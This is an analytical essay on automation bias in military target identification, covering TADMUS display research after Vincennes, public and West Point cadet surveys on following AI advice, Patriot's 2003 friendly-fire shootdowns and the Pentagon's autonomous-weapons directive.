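The US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after two opposite errors in the Persian Gulf. The captain of Stark did not fire on an aircraft that then attacked his ship, and the captain of Vincennes fired on an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), an officer with complete information would use about twelve variables to judge a contact, and two or three are rarely enough. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they worry more about one below 10,000. Flight 655 was between those heights, at 12,950 feet, when Vincennes fired, so its height alone was weak evidence of whether it was a threat. A change in height is more informative, but the large screens on Vincennes did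 not show it.

The researchers first watched experienced officers use existing displays in simulated encounters. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports mistakes much like those of 1988. Officers recalled track 7033 as 7003, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attached one track's history to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track to the end, regardless of new information. These officers were in no danger, so people can misremember a climb as a descent even when they don't fear for their lives.

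Earlier research had found that command teams mostly assess a situation by comparing events with something they have seen before. They did this in 87 percent of the relevant exchanges of information and worked out a new explanation in 12 percent. The designers built a prototype to help with both methods, and deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected track's speed, height, IFF and other data |
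| Track profile | A plot of its height and distance over time, with the reach of each side's weapons |
| Response manager | The planned responses to the track and when to make them |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it |
| Priority list | The most urgent tracks, in order |

Eight teams of expert officers tested the prototype. The study concentrated on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons for the commanding officer. Each team ran four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the existing displays alone and two with the prototype added.

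With the prototype, the teams picked out significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but there was no difference by the end, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. The teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against an imminent threat, though no more likely to warn aircraft or point a fire-control radar at them. They exchanged less sensor data by voice and had less need to clarify a track's speed, height or IFF. This matters because the captain of Vincennes learned the airliner's height from spoken reports.

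These results show better awareness and quicker defense, but not fewer mistaken shots. The published measures do not include how often a team fired on a neutral or friendly aircraft, and a display that merely made officers quicker to defend themselves would also have raised the defensive score. The officers thought the evidence display would help them avoid such shots, which is encouraging but only an opinion. The scoring of tactical actions may also be less reliable than it appears. It used a modified version of an earlier index, and Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that researchers had struggled to get different raters to agree when using that index.

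The experiment did not measure automation bias. The prototype ranked tracks and assessed threats, but Morrison and colleagues do not report testing whether officers would accept wrong assessments. The officers asked for a way to override the prototype's priorities and threat assessments, so they evidently expected to disagree with it sometimes.

For the larger test that was to end TADMUS, Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had the prototype and about five and a half hours of training with eight teams that had neither. The teams included an identification supervisor and a tactical information coordinator. On Vincennes, the people in those two posts had made the false F-14 identification and the false report of descent. Comparing the two groups could not separate the effect of the displays from that of the training, so the researchers also planned to use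 data from five teams that had tried the displays without the training. Four teams had completed the experiment by June 1999.

### How the public takes advice about an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simple task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, whereas TADMUS tested a few experts in a demanding simulation. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only urban adults.

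Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. Except in a control condition, they received advice after each answer and could then change it. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers randomized the type of adviser, its level of training and whether the advice was right.

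Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, which was the main measure. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, while those with a perfect practice score did so 18 percent of the time. The description of the adviser had a smaller effect. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how well tested this algorithm was.

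The paper's best-known result is that people's chance of changing an answer after AI advice varied with their background in AI, a score that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They infer that novices lean toward algorithm aversion, people with some knowledge lean toward automation bias, and those with the most knowledge strike a better balance.

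The estimates come from a statistical model in which the log-odds of changing an answer depend on the background score b as follows, with the other variables held constant:

log-odds = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

The curve peaks at b = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the model puts nearly all of them on the rising side of the curve. The 16 percent corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary statistics, the formula gives about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent at the low end.

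The hump may still be real, since the plain averages also rise and then fall, peaking near the average score of 0.22. The evidence that experts rely on AI less than complete novices do is much weaker, because it depends on a few people at the far end of the scale. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

### Why a changed answer proves neither bias nor aversion

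To interpret a changed answer, a researcher has to know whether the first answer and the advice were right.

| First answer | Advice | If the person keeps the answer | If the person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No sign of either error | Unexplained mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Possible automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Possible algorithm aversion | Correct use |
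| Wrong | Wrong | No sign of either error | Lucky correction |

Even the two cells marked "possible" do not prove a bias, because a sensible person will sometimes follow wrong advice. Suppose someone's first answer is right with probability a, the advice is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The chance that it is the advice is

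r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

When a person and an aid disagree, the aid is more likely to be right if it is more accurate than the person overall. A person who is right 60 percent of the time and has an aid that is right 90 percent of the time should adopt the aid's answer whenever they disagree, because the aid will be right in 86 percent of those cases. In the other 14 percent, the person will follow wrong advice without being careless.

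In the Horowitz and Kahn experiment, random assignment made the advice right about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so someone with that level of skill had almost nothing to gain or lose by following the advice. The 23 percent figure therefore measures willingness to take advice, but doesn't show whether people took too much or too little. Participants had been told nothing that would reveal how poor the advice was, so it was reasonable for them to trust an algorithm with "extensive testing".

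In a further analysis, Horowitz and Kahn separated changes that corrected a mistake from changes that spoiled a right answer. Among people with poor practice scores, corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent of changes as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence of good judgement than the switching curve, because it shows whether the changes helped.

### West Point cadets compared with the public

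Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit, taking a median of 12 minutes. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Before receiving any advice, the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They also scored higher on background in AI but were less inclined to think that AI is more accurate than people.

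Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The paper gives two sets of overall rates, 14 percent against 23 and 6.5 percent against 11.6, without reconciling them, but in both the cadets changed roughly 60 percent as often. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to them. Neither factor had a significant effect on the young civilians.

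The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when participants changed their answer to follow wrong advice, and as algorithm aversion when they didn't follow correct advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
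| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The first difference is statistically significant, even after adjusting for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, sex and age. In the adjusted model, the predicted rate of following wrong advice is 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. This is fairly good evidence that these cadets were harder to mislead.

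The evidence on aversion is much less clear. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but it appears to have included the other rounds too. The totals in the table are close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind that random assignment would produce, about 524 for the cadets and about 1,560 for the public. The rates in the table, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are also about half the 8.3 and 18.2 percent rates for wrong advice, as would be expected if half the rounds in the table had right advice.

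If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, so 229 "rejections" would mean that they rejected 89 percent of the correct advice. That is hard to believe, because they could already identify most of the aircraft.

A rough reconstruction shows how much this could matter, assuming that half the advice was right and that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice.

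| Estimate | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with right advice | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong, so the advice disagreed | 59 | 382 |
| Changed to the right answer | 29 | 78 |
| Share of disagreements in which they rejected right advice | 51% | 80% |

On these estimates, the cadets were considerably less averse than the public. The researchers had predicted this before they saw the results, but concluded that the two groups were equally averse. The estimates are uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit, and first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure. They also imply that the public changed to a wrong answer almost twice as often as to a right one (143 times against 78), which is odd for people who were close to guessing. The coding may have some other feature that the published totals don't show. Even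 so, the estimates are a reason to doubt the paper's claim that aversion was far more common than bias.

However the aversion result is interpreted, the study cannot show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians, because participants were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were American volunteers surveyed in 2025, 72 percent of them men, while the civilians came from nine countries and were surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time doesn't matter because the task does not depend on knowing about technology. They also suggest that the cadets' greater knowledge of AI put them further along the Dunning-Kruger curve, but in their adjusted model, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. That model tested only for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed one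 that rises and then falls. A simpler possibility is that cadets are good at telling aircraft apart and had less reason to follow the advice. Practice score did not predict errors either, although five rounds measure skill only crudely.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Both surveys described the adviser's testing in words. Other experiments have given users something closer to a reliability figure, which in principle lets them decide how much to rely on the aid.

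Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 people look for targets with the help of an imperfect diagnostic aid. The aid was either an expert or a novice, and its confidence was 75, 50 or 25 percent. Participants were more willing to comply with an expert aid that was highly confident. This is sensible if the aid is right about 75 times in 100 when it reports 75 percent confidence, but it leads people into error if the stated confidence is too high. Compliance, like switching, therefore shows that people used the information, but not whether they were right to use it.

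Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments by Canadian defense researchers on aids that help soldiers tell friend from foe. The experiments examined how an aid's reliability affected trust and use. Users' trust did not necessarily match the aid's reliability, but trust still influenced how much they used the aid. The third experiment varied how the screen presented reliability. Users' sensitivity increased when a graphical element visibly degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display showed both the identification and the reliability information than when the two were shown separately.

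Sensitivity has a precise meaning in such experiments. It is the ability to tell enemies from friends, apart from any general readiness to shoot. The usual measure is

d′ = z(share of enemies fired on) − z(share of friends fired on)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In the earlier example of hostility scores, a firing threshold of 50 hits 84 percent of enemies and 16 percent of friends, so d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Lowering the threshold to 40 leaves d′ at about 2. A rise in sensitivity is therefore better news than a fall in friendly fire alone, which a nervous soldier can achieve by hardly shooting at all.

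On Gettysburg, a fading symbol could have warned the new watch team that IFF was failing, but only if the system had detected its own fault. A system may not detect an intermittent software failure. Displays like those Bryant describes help only when someone has measured the aid's reliability in the conditions where people use it.

### What a calm task can show about a crew

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. The later survey undermines that argument, because cadets were far more accurate than civilians of the same age and less easily misled. A trained Patriot or Aegis crew might therefore differ from both groups.

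The order of events also differed. Survey participants gave their own answer before hearing the machine's, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol from the start and may never have formed an independent opinion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. Because the surveys always supplied an explicit answer, they also could not reproduce the problem on Gettysburg, where the crew read the lack of a friendly label as evidence of an enemy.

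Trust also grows with experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A 12-minute survey with advice that is right half the time cannot build the trust that Patriot crews acquired through training. The surveys may therefore understate how readily a crew accepts a label that has nearly always been right.

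The surveys could also overstate how often operators follow bad advice. A participant who follows it in a survey loses nothing, and a real operator might check harder when lives depend on the answer. The effect of pressure is easier to predict. In the TADMUS baseline tests, Morrison and colleagues found that compressed time and ambiguous information made biases worse, including the tendency to fix on one task. The surveys' deadlines of 7 or 10 seconds were shorter than the minute the Tornado battery had, but participants had only one picture to judge, with no other tracks, no radio calls and no missile that might be about to hit them. Even the Navy's simulator left out most of the fatigue, noise, heat and fear that Hutchins and colleagues list among the conditions of real operations.

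The percentages from these surveys should therefore not be used as error rates for a crew. The comparisons within a study are more useful. If cadets respond to a sentence about testing when nothing is at stake, it is worth testing whether busy operators respond to a measured false-alarm rate. That would require an experiment that none of these studies reports, in which trained teams in a simulator receive some wrong missile labels and only half the teams know how often the labels are wrong. Kahn and colleagues propose team experiments on a related question, whether orders to trust a system produce the same errors as an operator's own bias. The Patriot force operated under such orders, which a survey of individuals cannot reproduce.

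## What armed forces changed after the shootdowns

After shooting down an airliner in 1988 and friendly jets in 2003, the US services changed some of their equipment, training and rules. Documents cite the shootdowns as the reason for some of these changes, but the connection to the others is a guess. It is often hard to tell how much of a promised reform reached the crews.

### After 1988: guidance, displays and contact with airliners

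The Navy's guidance changed fastest after the loss of Flight 655. General Crist ordered a correction to the standing order under which every track from Iran was initially assumed to be an enemy. The correction was directly linked to the shootdown, cost nothing and needed no new equipment.

The TADMUS programme of display research also grew out of the errors on Stark and Vincennes, but its effect on ships is harder to show. Its prototype plotted a track's altitude over time, which would have exposed the false report of a descent, but researchers were still testing it with crews in June 1999, almost 11 years after the shootdown. The Gettysburg case does not settle the question, because missing friendly identifications misled the cruiser's crew, not a wrong altitude.

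Contact with civilian air traffic is the least documented of the three. Vincennes had a printed flight schedule and one radio for the civilian band, so its crew could not easily learn that an airliner was leaving 27 minutes late. Someone ashore would have had to send the ships actual departure times, and the controllers who knew those times worked for Iran. Flight PS752 suggests that cooperation between governments would not have been enough. In 2020 the Iranian military itself approved the airliner's departure, and there is still no evidence that word of this reached the launcher's operator.

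### Patriot's equipment after 2003

The US Army acknowledged that Patriot needed repairs. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), an article about the loss of the two jets, quotes an Army statement that the corrective actions combined hardware modifications, software changes and updated tactics. The Army did not name any specific modification. A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, said only that the Army had taken action and that only the Army could discuss it.

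Without a list, outsiders cannot tell whether the Army fixed the faults that mattered most. Theodore Postol, the MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 Gulf War, suspected two, the first of which was interference between radars. The United States had deployed 40 batteries and its allies 22, and some radars may have picked up signals from others nearby and displayed targets that did not exist. John Pike, who ran the think tank Globalsecurity.org, told the magazine that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

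Postol also suspected a problem with the interceptor, which should search for its target only within a limited area. He said two of the missiles had made large course corrections to reach jets on very different paths from the supposed targets. If he was right, better homing logic might have saved Lieutenant White even after a mistaken launch, because a seeker that rejected everything far from a ballistic missile's expected path would have found nothing to hit. Such a seeker might also have rejected some real missiles whose paths the ground radar had predicted badly.

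Hawley confirms that after the shootdowns, the Army modified the chain of command and control to add oversight of Patriot units' engagement decisions. He does not describe the new steps or how long they take.

The effort to improve IFF was already under way in 2001, before the shootdowns. They may have made the work more urgent, but progress was slow. In the 2013 trial, Patriot still could not make full use of Mode 5's final query before firing.

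Improvements in communications are also hard to assess, partly because the 2003 failure was not purely technical. The battery that shot down the Tornado went into action before its data link had arrived. A commander who urgently needs missile defense could make the same choice today, however good the new equipment is.

### What changed in crew training

Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong its most important change. By 2017, Army courses included incidents similar to those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Hawley describes these changes as a response to the shootdowns. They also address the unquestioning trust in the system that the Army's inquiry had criticised most.

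The Army did much less to lengthen training or keep operators in their jobs longer. Hawley found that courses and unit training had not become substantially longer, and that the Army had added most of the new material to an old curriculum. The Army had not adopted new approaches that researchers had recommended. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient at managing an air battle. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test went off script and crews met a situation they had not trained for.

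Those failures in unscripted situations also cast doubt on certification, because a crew can pass a scripted examination by learning the script. Before the war, training had concentrated on the drills crews needed to be certified for duty. Hawley thought the Army had only partly corrected this.

His account gives no count of the test incidents and no comparison with the years before 2003, so it can't show whether they had become rarer. It is also nine years old, and the courses may have changed since.

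### Directive 3000.09 and its origins

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's stated aim was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The directive's list of possible causes began with four that had contributed to the Patriot shootdowns: human error, failures in the interaction between people and machines, malfunctions and degraded communications.

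That resemblance is suggestive, but the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not mention any shootdown. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive (Scharre 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*), also wrote the preface to Hawley's report and called the lessons of Patriot vital. But he wrote that preface just over four years after the directive, so it does not show what the drafters had in mind.

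The 2023 revision has even less to do with the shootdowns. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core of the policy was unchanged and that the department updated it because of advances in technology, changes to the department's organisation and a different security environment. The department also said in its announcement that its rules require it to reissue directives periodically. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limit on developing autonomous weapons.

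### What the directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. By these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and autonomous in automatic mode.

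A semi-autonomous weapon's computer may find, track and identify potential targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the choice of target. The battery that shot down the Tornado may well have met this condition, since its crew decided to launch after the computer labelled the aircraft a missile. Classifying the battery as semi-autonomous would therefore give little indication of how much the crew depended on the computer.

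#### Human judgement over force

The directive requires both classes of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by choosing the mode, the criteria and the area, which is the only way automatic defense can work when there are only seconds to respond.

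The same flexibility makes the clause difficult to violate. Hawley describes a similar, older requirement that air defense systems remain under "positive human control". Nobody clearly defined it, and in his experience the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or operated the systems. Officials confidently declared that they met it, even if that meant little more than having somebody at the console.

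#### Realistic testing

The testing clause requires realistic trials of weapons, including against an adversary who adapts. The trials must give enough confidence that a weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or request more input from the operator. Engineers who later change the software must check that they have not degraded the weapon's safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests.

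This last duty applies well to Patriot in 2003, when the Army used a system designed for heavy missile attack beneath thousands of friendly flights. But more testing alone might not have helped, since the Army had not fully acted on the misclassifications found in earlier trials. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and lets senior officials decide how much that is, so they could still accept the risk after a bad test result.

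#### Understandable interfaces

The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. By Hawley's account, the tactical director lacked this information before the F/A-18 was shot down. He ordered the launchers to ready as a preparation, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired. A console that displayed "this launcher will fire when ready" might have stopped him from giving the order.

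The interface must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. On Gettysburg, good feedback would have shown the new watch team that IFF was unreliable. The feedback requirement is much harder to meet for an intermittent fault like that one, because the system has to detect the fault before it can report it.

#### Operator training

The directive requires the services to certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, and to review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. A Patriot crew trained to this standard in 2003 would have known that a descending jet could resemble an anti-radiation missile. But the directive sets no minimum length of training or time in the job, both of which Hawley found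 had barely changed, so a service could certify its crews based on drills and claim to comply.

#### Unintended engagements

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This wording fits these cases slightly awkwardly, because every crew meant to hit the track it fired at but had misidentified it. But the directive lists human error among the causes of failure, so the definition is evidently meant to cover mistaken identity.

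The directive requires services to reduce the risk of such engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean eliminating the risk by never firing. It therefore treats failing to engage an enemy as an error too, but leaves commanders to decide how much weight to give each error.

### The exemption for fast or massed attacks

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must again approve it before the services field it. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. An exempt weapon must have an operator supervising it, select only equipment as targets, and defend an occupied installation or a crewed platform such as a ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Patriot's automatic mode and the automatic modes of shipboard defenses are likely candidates for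 the exemption.

The exemption removes only the senior review. The clauses on judgement, testing, interfaces and training still apply. Officials must also document why a weapon qualifies, before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders may not use the weapon outside the exempt purposes without specific approval.

The exemption covers attacks that are either time-critical or saturation attacks. Patriot crews in Iraq faced nine missiles in 30 days, far too few for a saturation attack, but they had very little time to respond to each one. The exemption would therefore probably have covered a battery defending a base in automatic mode, even though the Defense Science Board thought such heavily automated operation suited only a large attack. It also applies regardless of how many friendly aircraft are overhead, the factor that did most to make automatic classification dangerous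 in that war.

Eligibility also depends on the weapon's intended use, so a battery that the Army intends to use against missiles qualifies even if its computer misidentifies a jet as a missile.

The senior review's practical effect on weapons outside the exemption is unclear. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a defense official said he could not comment on individual weapons.

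### The directive's status in late 2026

President Trump ordered another revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update it, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. There is no clear public evidence that the department met the deadline. The 2023 wording on human judgement was still in force later in June, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The 2023 version remains the latest whose contents are known.

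The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This describes supervisory control, which Hawley concluded people perform badly. The memorandum also orders the services to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, so the revision could either loosen or tighten the approval process.

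Other military guidance is moving toward more autonomy. NDTV reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. In the new text, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and, in an appendix on past difficulties with automation, cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking or "proactive communications". The warning about communications fits the Gettysburg case well, although the report does not connect the two. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for a command that would speed up the adoption of autonomous systems but will not exist for about a year.

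Some members of Congress want to put limits in law, which a defense secretary cannot rewrite. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved the provision in July. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include such limits.

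The definition of an autonomous weapon is also in dispute. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the weapon itself. The Tornado case supports this, because the decisive error was in the classification software and would have been just as dangerous if a person had controlled every launcher.

### Patriot practice and Aegis practice

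A 2024 study of automation bias by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. According to the study, the Army tends to trust the system while the Navy tends to keep people in charge, largely because of differences in doctrine, training and certification. If that is right, two services with similar technology can face very different risks.

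The shootdowns are a reasonable first test of this contrast.

| | Patriot, 2003 | Aegis, 1988 | Aegis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's output | A false missile label | Correct height, no aircraft type | Unknown track, with IFF failing |
| Source of the hostile judgement | The computer, then the crew | A standing order, then the crew | The crew |
| Decision to launch | By people, perhaps unintentionally for the F/A-18 | By the captain | By the captain |
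| Gap in training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Two missed exercises | A ten-day exercise cut to two |

The contrast accurately describes where the errors began. Patriot crews accepted a computer's wrong answer, while both Aegis crews reached a wrong answer themselves. It explains less well what the Navy learned. People were already choosing the targets and ordering the launches on Vincennes, so the Navy's preference for human control cannot be simply a lesson of that shootdown. That preference also did not prevent the next one, in which Gettysburg's crew fired on two friendly jets that the computer had not labeled hostile.

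The last row of the table suggests that the Navy's training advantage is also less secure than the contrast implies. The Navy sent both Vincennes and Gettysburg into combat without the practice that its demanding standards assume.

Hawley also contrasts Patriot units with what researchers call high-reliability organisations, which perform dangerous work with few accidents because their members stay alert to small errors. His examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Patriot units did not qualify in 2003 and, he thought, still did not in 2017. But Gettysburg was escorting a carrier, and its crew did not know which of that carrier's jets were still in the air, so a careful culture in one part of a navy evidently does not spread to other parts by itself.

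None of this shows which service is safer. Patriot shot down two friendly jets in less than two weeks, while Aegis ships made their two mistakes 36 years apart, but Patriot was facing ballistic missiles in airspace crowded with coalition flights. The Navy's good overall record in the Red Sea is also hard to interpret because nobody has published how often its ships had to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

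### Does control make a weapon stronger?

Supporters of tighter control can argue that it has military as well as moral benefits. A weapon that sometimes kills its own side is much less useful, because pilots avoid it or attack it and commanders stop letting it fire. Events in 2003 support this. An F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery the day after the Tornado was shot down, and after White's death the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval.

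That restriction outlasted the war. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar limits were still in place and that the Air Force still had authority over every Patriot shot. For nearly 14 years, two mistakes had limited the Army's freedom to use its main air defense weapon. Commanders would have had less reason to restrict Patriot if it had identified aircraft more reliably or if its crews had been better able to catch its errors.

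But having to ask permission takes time that a crew may not have. Bertuccelli's rough figures allow 50 to 100 seconds for a crew to detect a ballistic missile, verify it and prepare a launch. Suppose the interceptor then needs another 30 seconds (an invented figure) to reach its target. The table shows how long the crew could wait for an answer from outside.

| Missile's flight time | Quick crew | Slow crew |
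|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 100 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 7 minutes | 340 seconds | 290 seconds |

An approval that took two minutes would come too late for the three-minute missile, no matter how quickly the crew acted. It would come in time for the seven-minute missile, but the crew might not have time for a second shot if the first missed.

The 2003 figures show how high that price could be. At best, outside approval would have saved two jets. If the delay had let k of the nine Iraqi missiles through, with M the harm from each missile and F the harm from losing a jet, the trade would have been worthwhile only if

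k × M < 2 × F

If the restriction let even one missile through, it would have been worthwhile only if that missile did less harm than the loss of both jets. That might be true of a missile that fell in the desert, but it would not be true of one that hit a crowded camp. No such missile came after the restriction began, so the coalition did not suffer that harm.

Requiring approval only for certain types of target causes less delay than requiring it for all of them. A rule that required approval only for supposed anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado without delaying any of the nine intercepts. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because the soldiers believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. To prevent that error, the Army needed to improve the decision without slowing it, for example with better software, an unambiguous firing command or a more expert crew.

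The short courses and recurring test errors suggest, on the more pessimistic reading, that those are the lessons that faded. Hawley blames part of this on how the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix requirements at the start and leave most of the serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. He saw the same pattern in the programs to develop Patriot's successors, so the next system's interface problems may also be discovered too late.

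Commanders changed rules of engagement within days, because that took only an order. Reforms that needed years of training, longer postings or a redesigned system moved slowly or stalled. The new rules may even have weakened the case for these slower reforms, since an Army that needs the Air Force's approval for every shot has less reason to invest in crews who can decide for themselves. Hawley does not make that argument, and he does not say how many engagements the approval rule has delayed or prevented, so its full drawbacks are unknown.

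## What the cases imply for AI that identifies targets

The computer that labelled the Tornado a missile in 2003 compared the jet's flight with criteria that people had written. Newer identification software often uses a trained classifier, which derives its criteria from data instead. Engineers collect many tracks of known identity, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match those identities as closely as possible.

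### Written rules and learned ones

A written rule might label a track a missile if it flies faster than 250 metres a second, descends faster than 50 metres a second and does not answer IFF. A very small classifier might instead compute a score from speed and rate of descent:

s = −6 + 0.01 × speed + 0.04 × descent

It would then convert the score, s, into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), that the track is a hostile weapon. The training program sets the numbers −6, 0.01 and 0.04. The table shows the results this invented classifier would give for four objects.

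| Object | Speed (m/s) | Descent (m/s) | Probability of a hostile weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in level flight | 230 | 0 | 2% |
| Fighter diving toward its base | 280 | 60 | 31% |
| Anti-radiation missile | 700 | 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Slow attack drone | 50 | 0 | 0.4% |

The written rule would label the diving fighter a missile if its transponder had failed. The classifier is less certain, which is an improvement if someone treats the 31 percent as a reason to check. Both methods miss the drone. An engineer can see from the written rule that nothing slow will meet it. The classifier gives a confident answer about the drone even if its training data contained no drones. An engineer could still predict this mistake from the classifier's three numbers, but real classifiers can have millions, and nobody can predict their mistakes just by reading the numbers.

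A trained classifier is harder to test than explicit criteria like Patriot's. The British board that investigated the loss of the Tornado could conclude from Patriot's criteria that they were too broad for Iraq. If Patriot had used a trained classifier, the board would have had to examine the training data and test many flight paths similar to the Tornado's.

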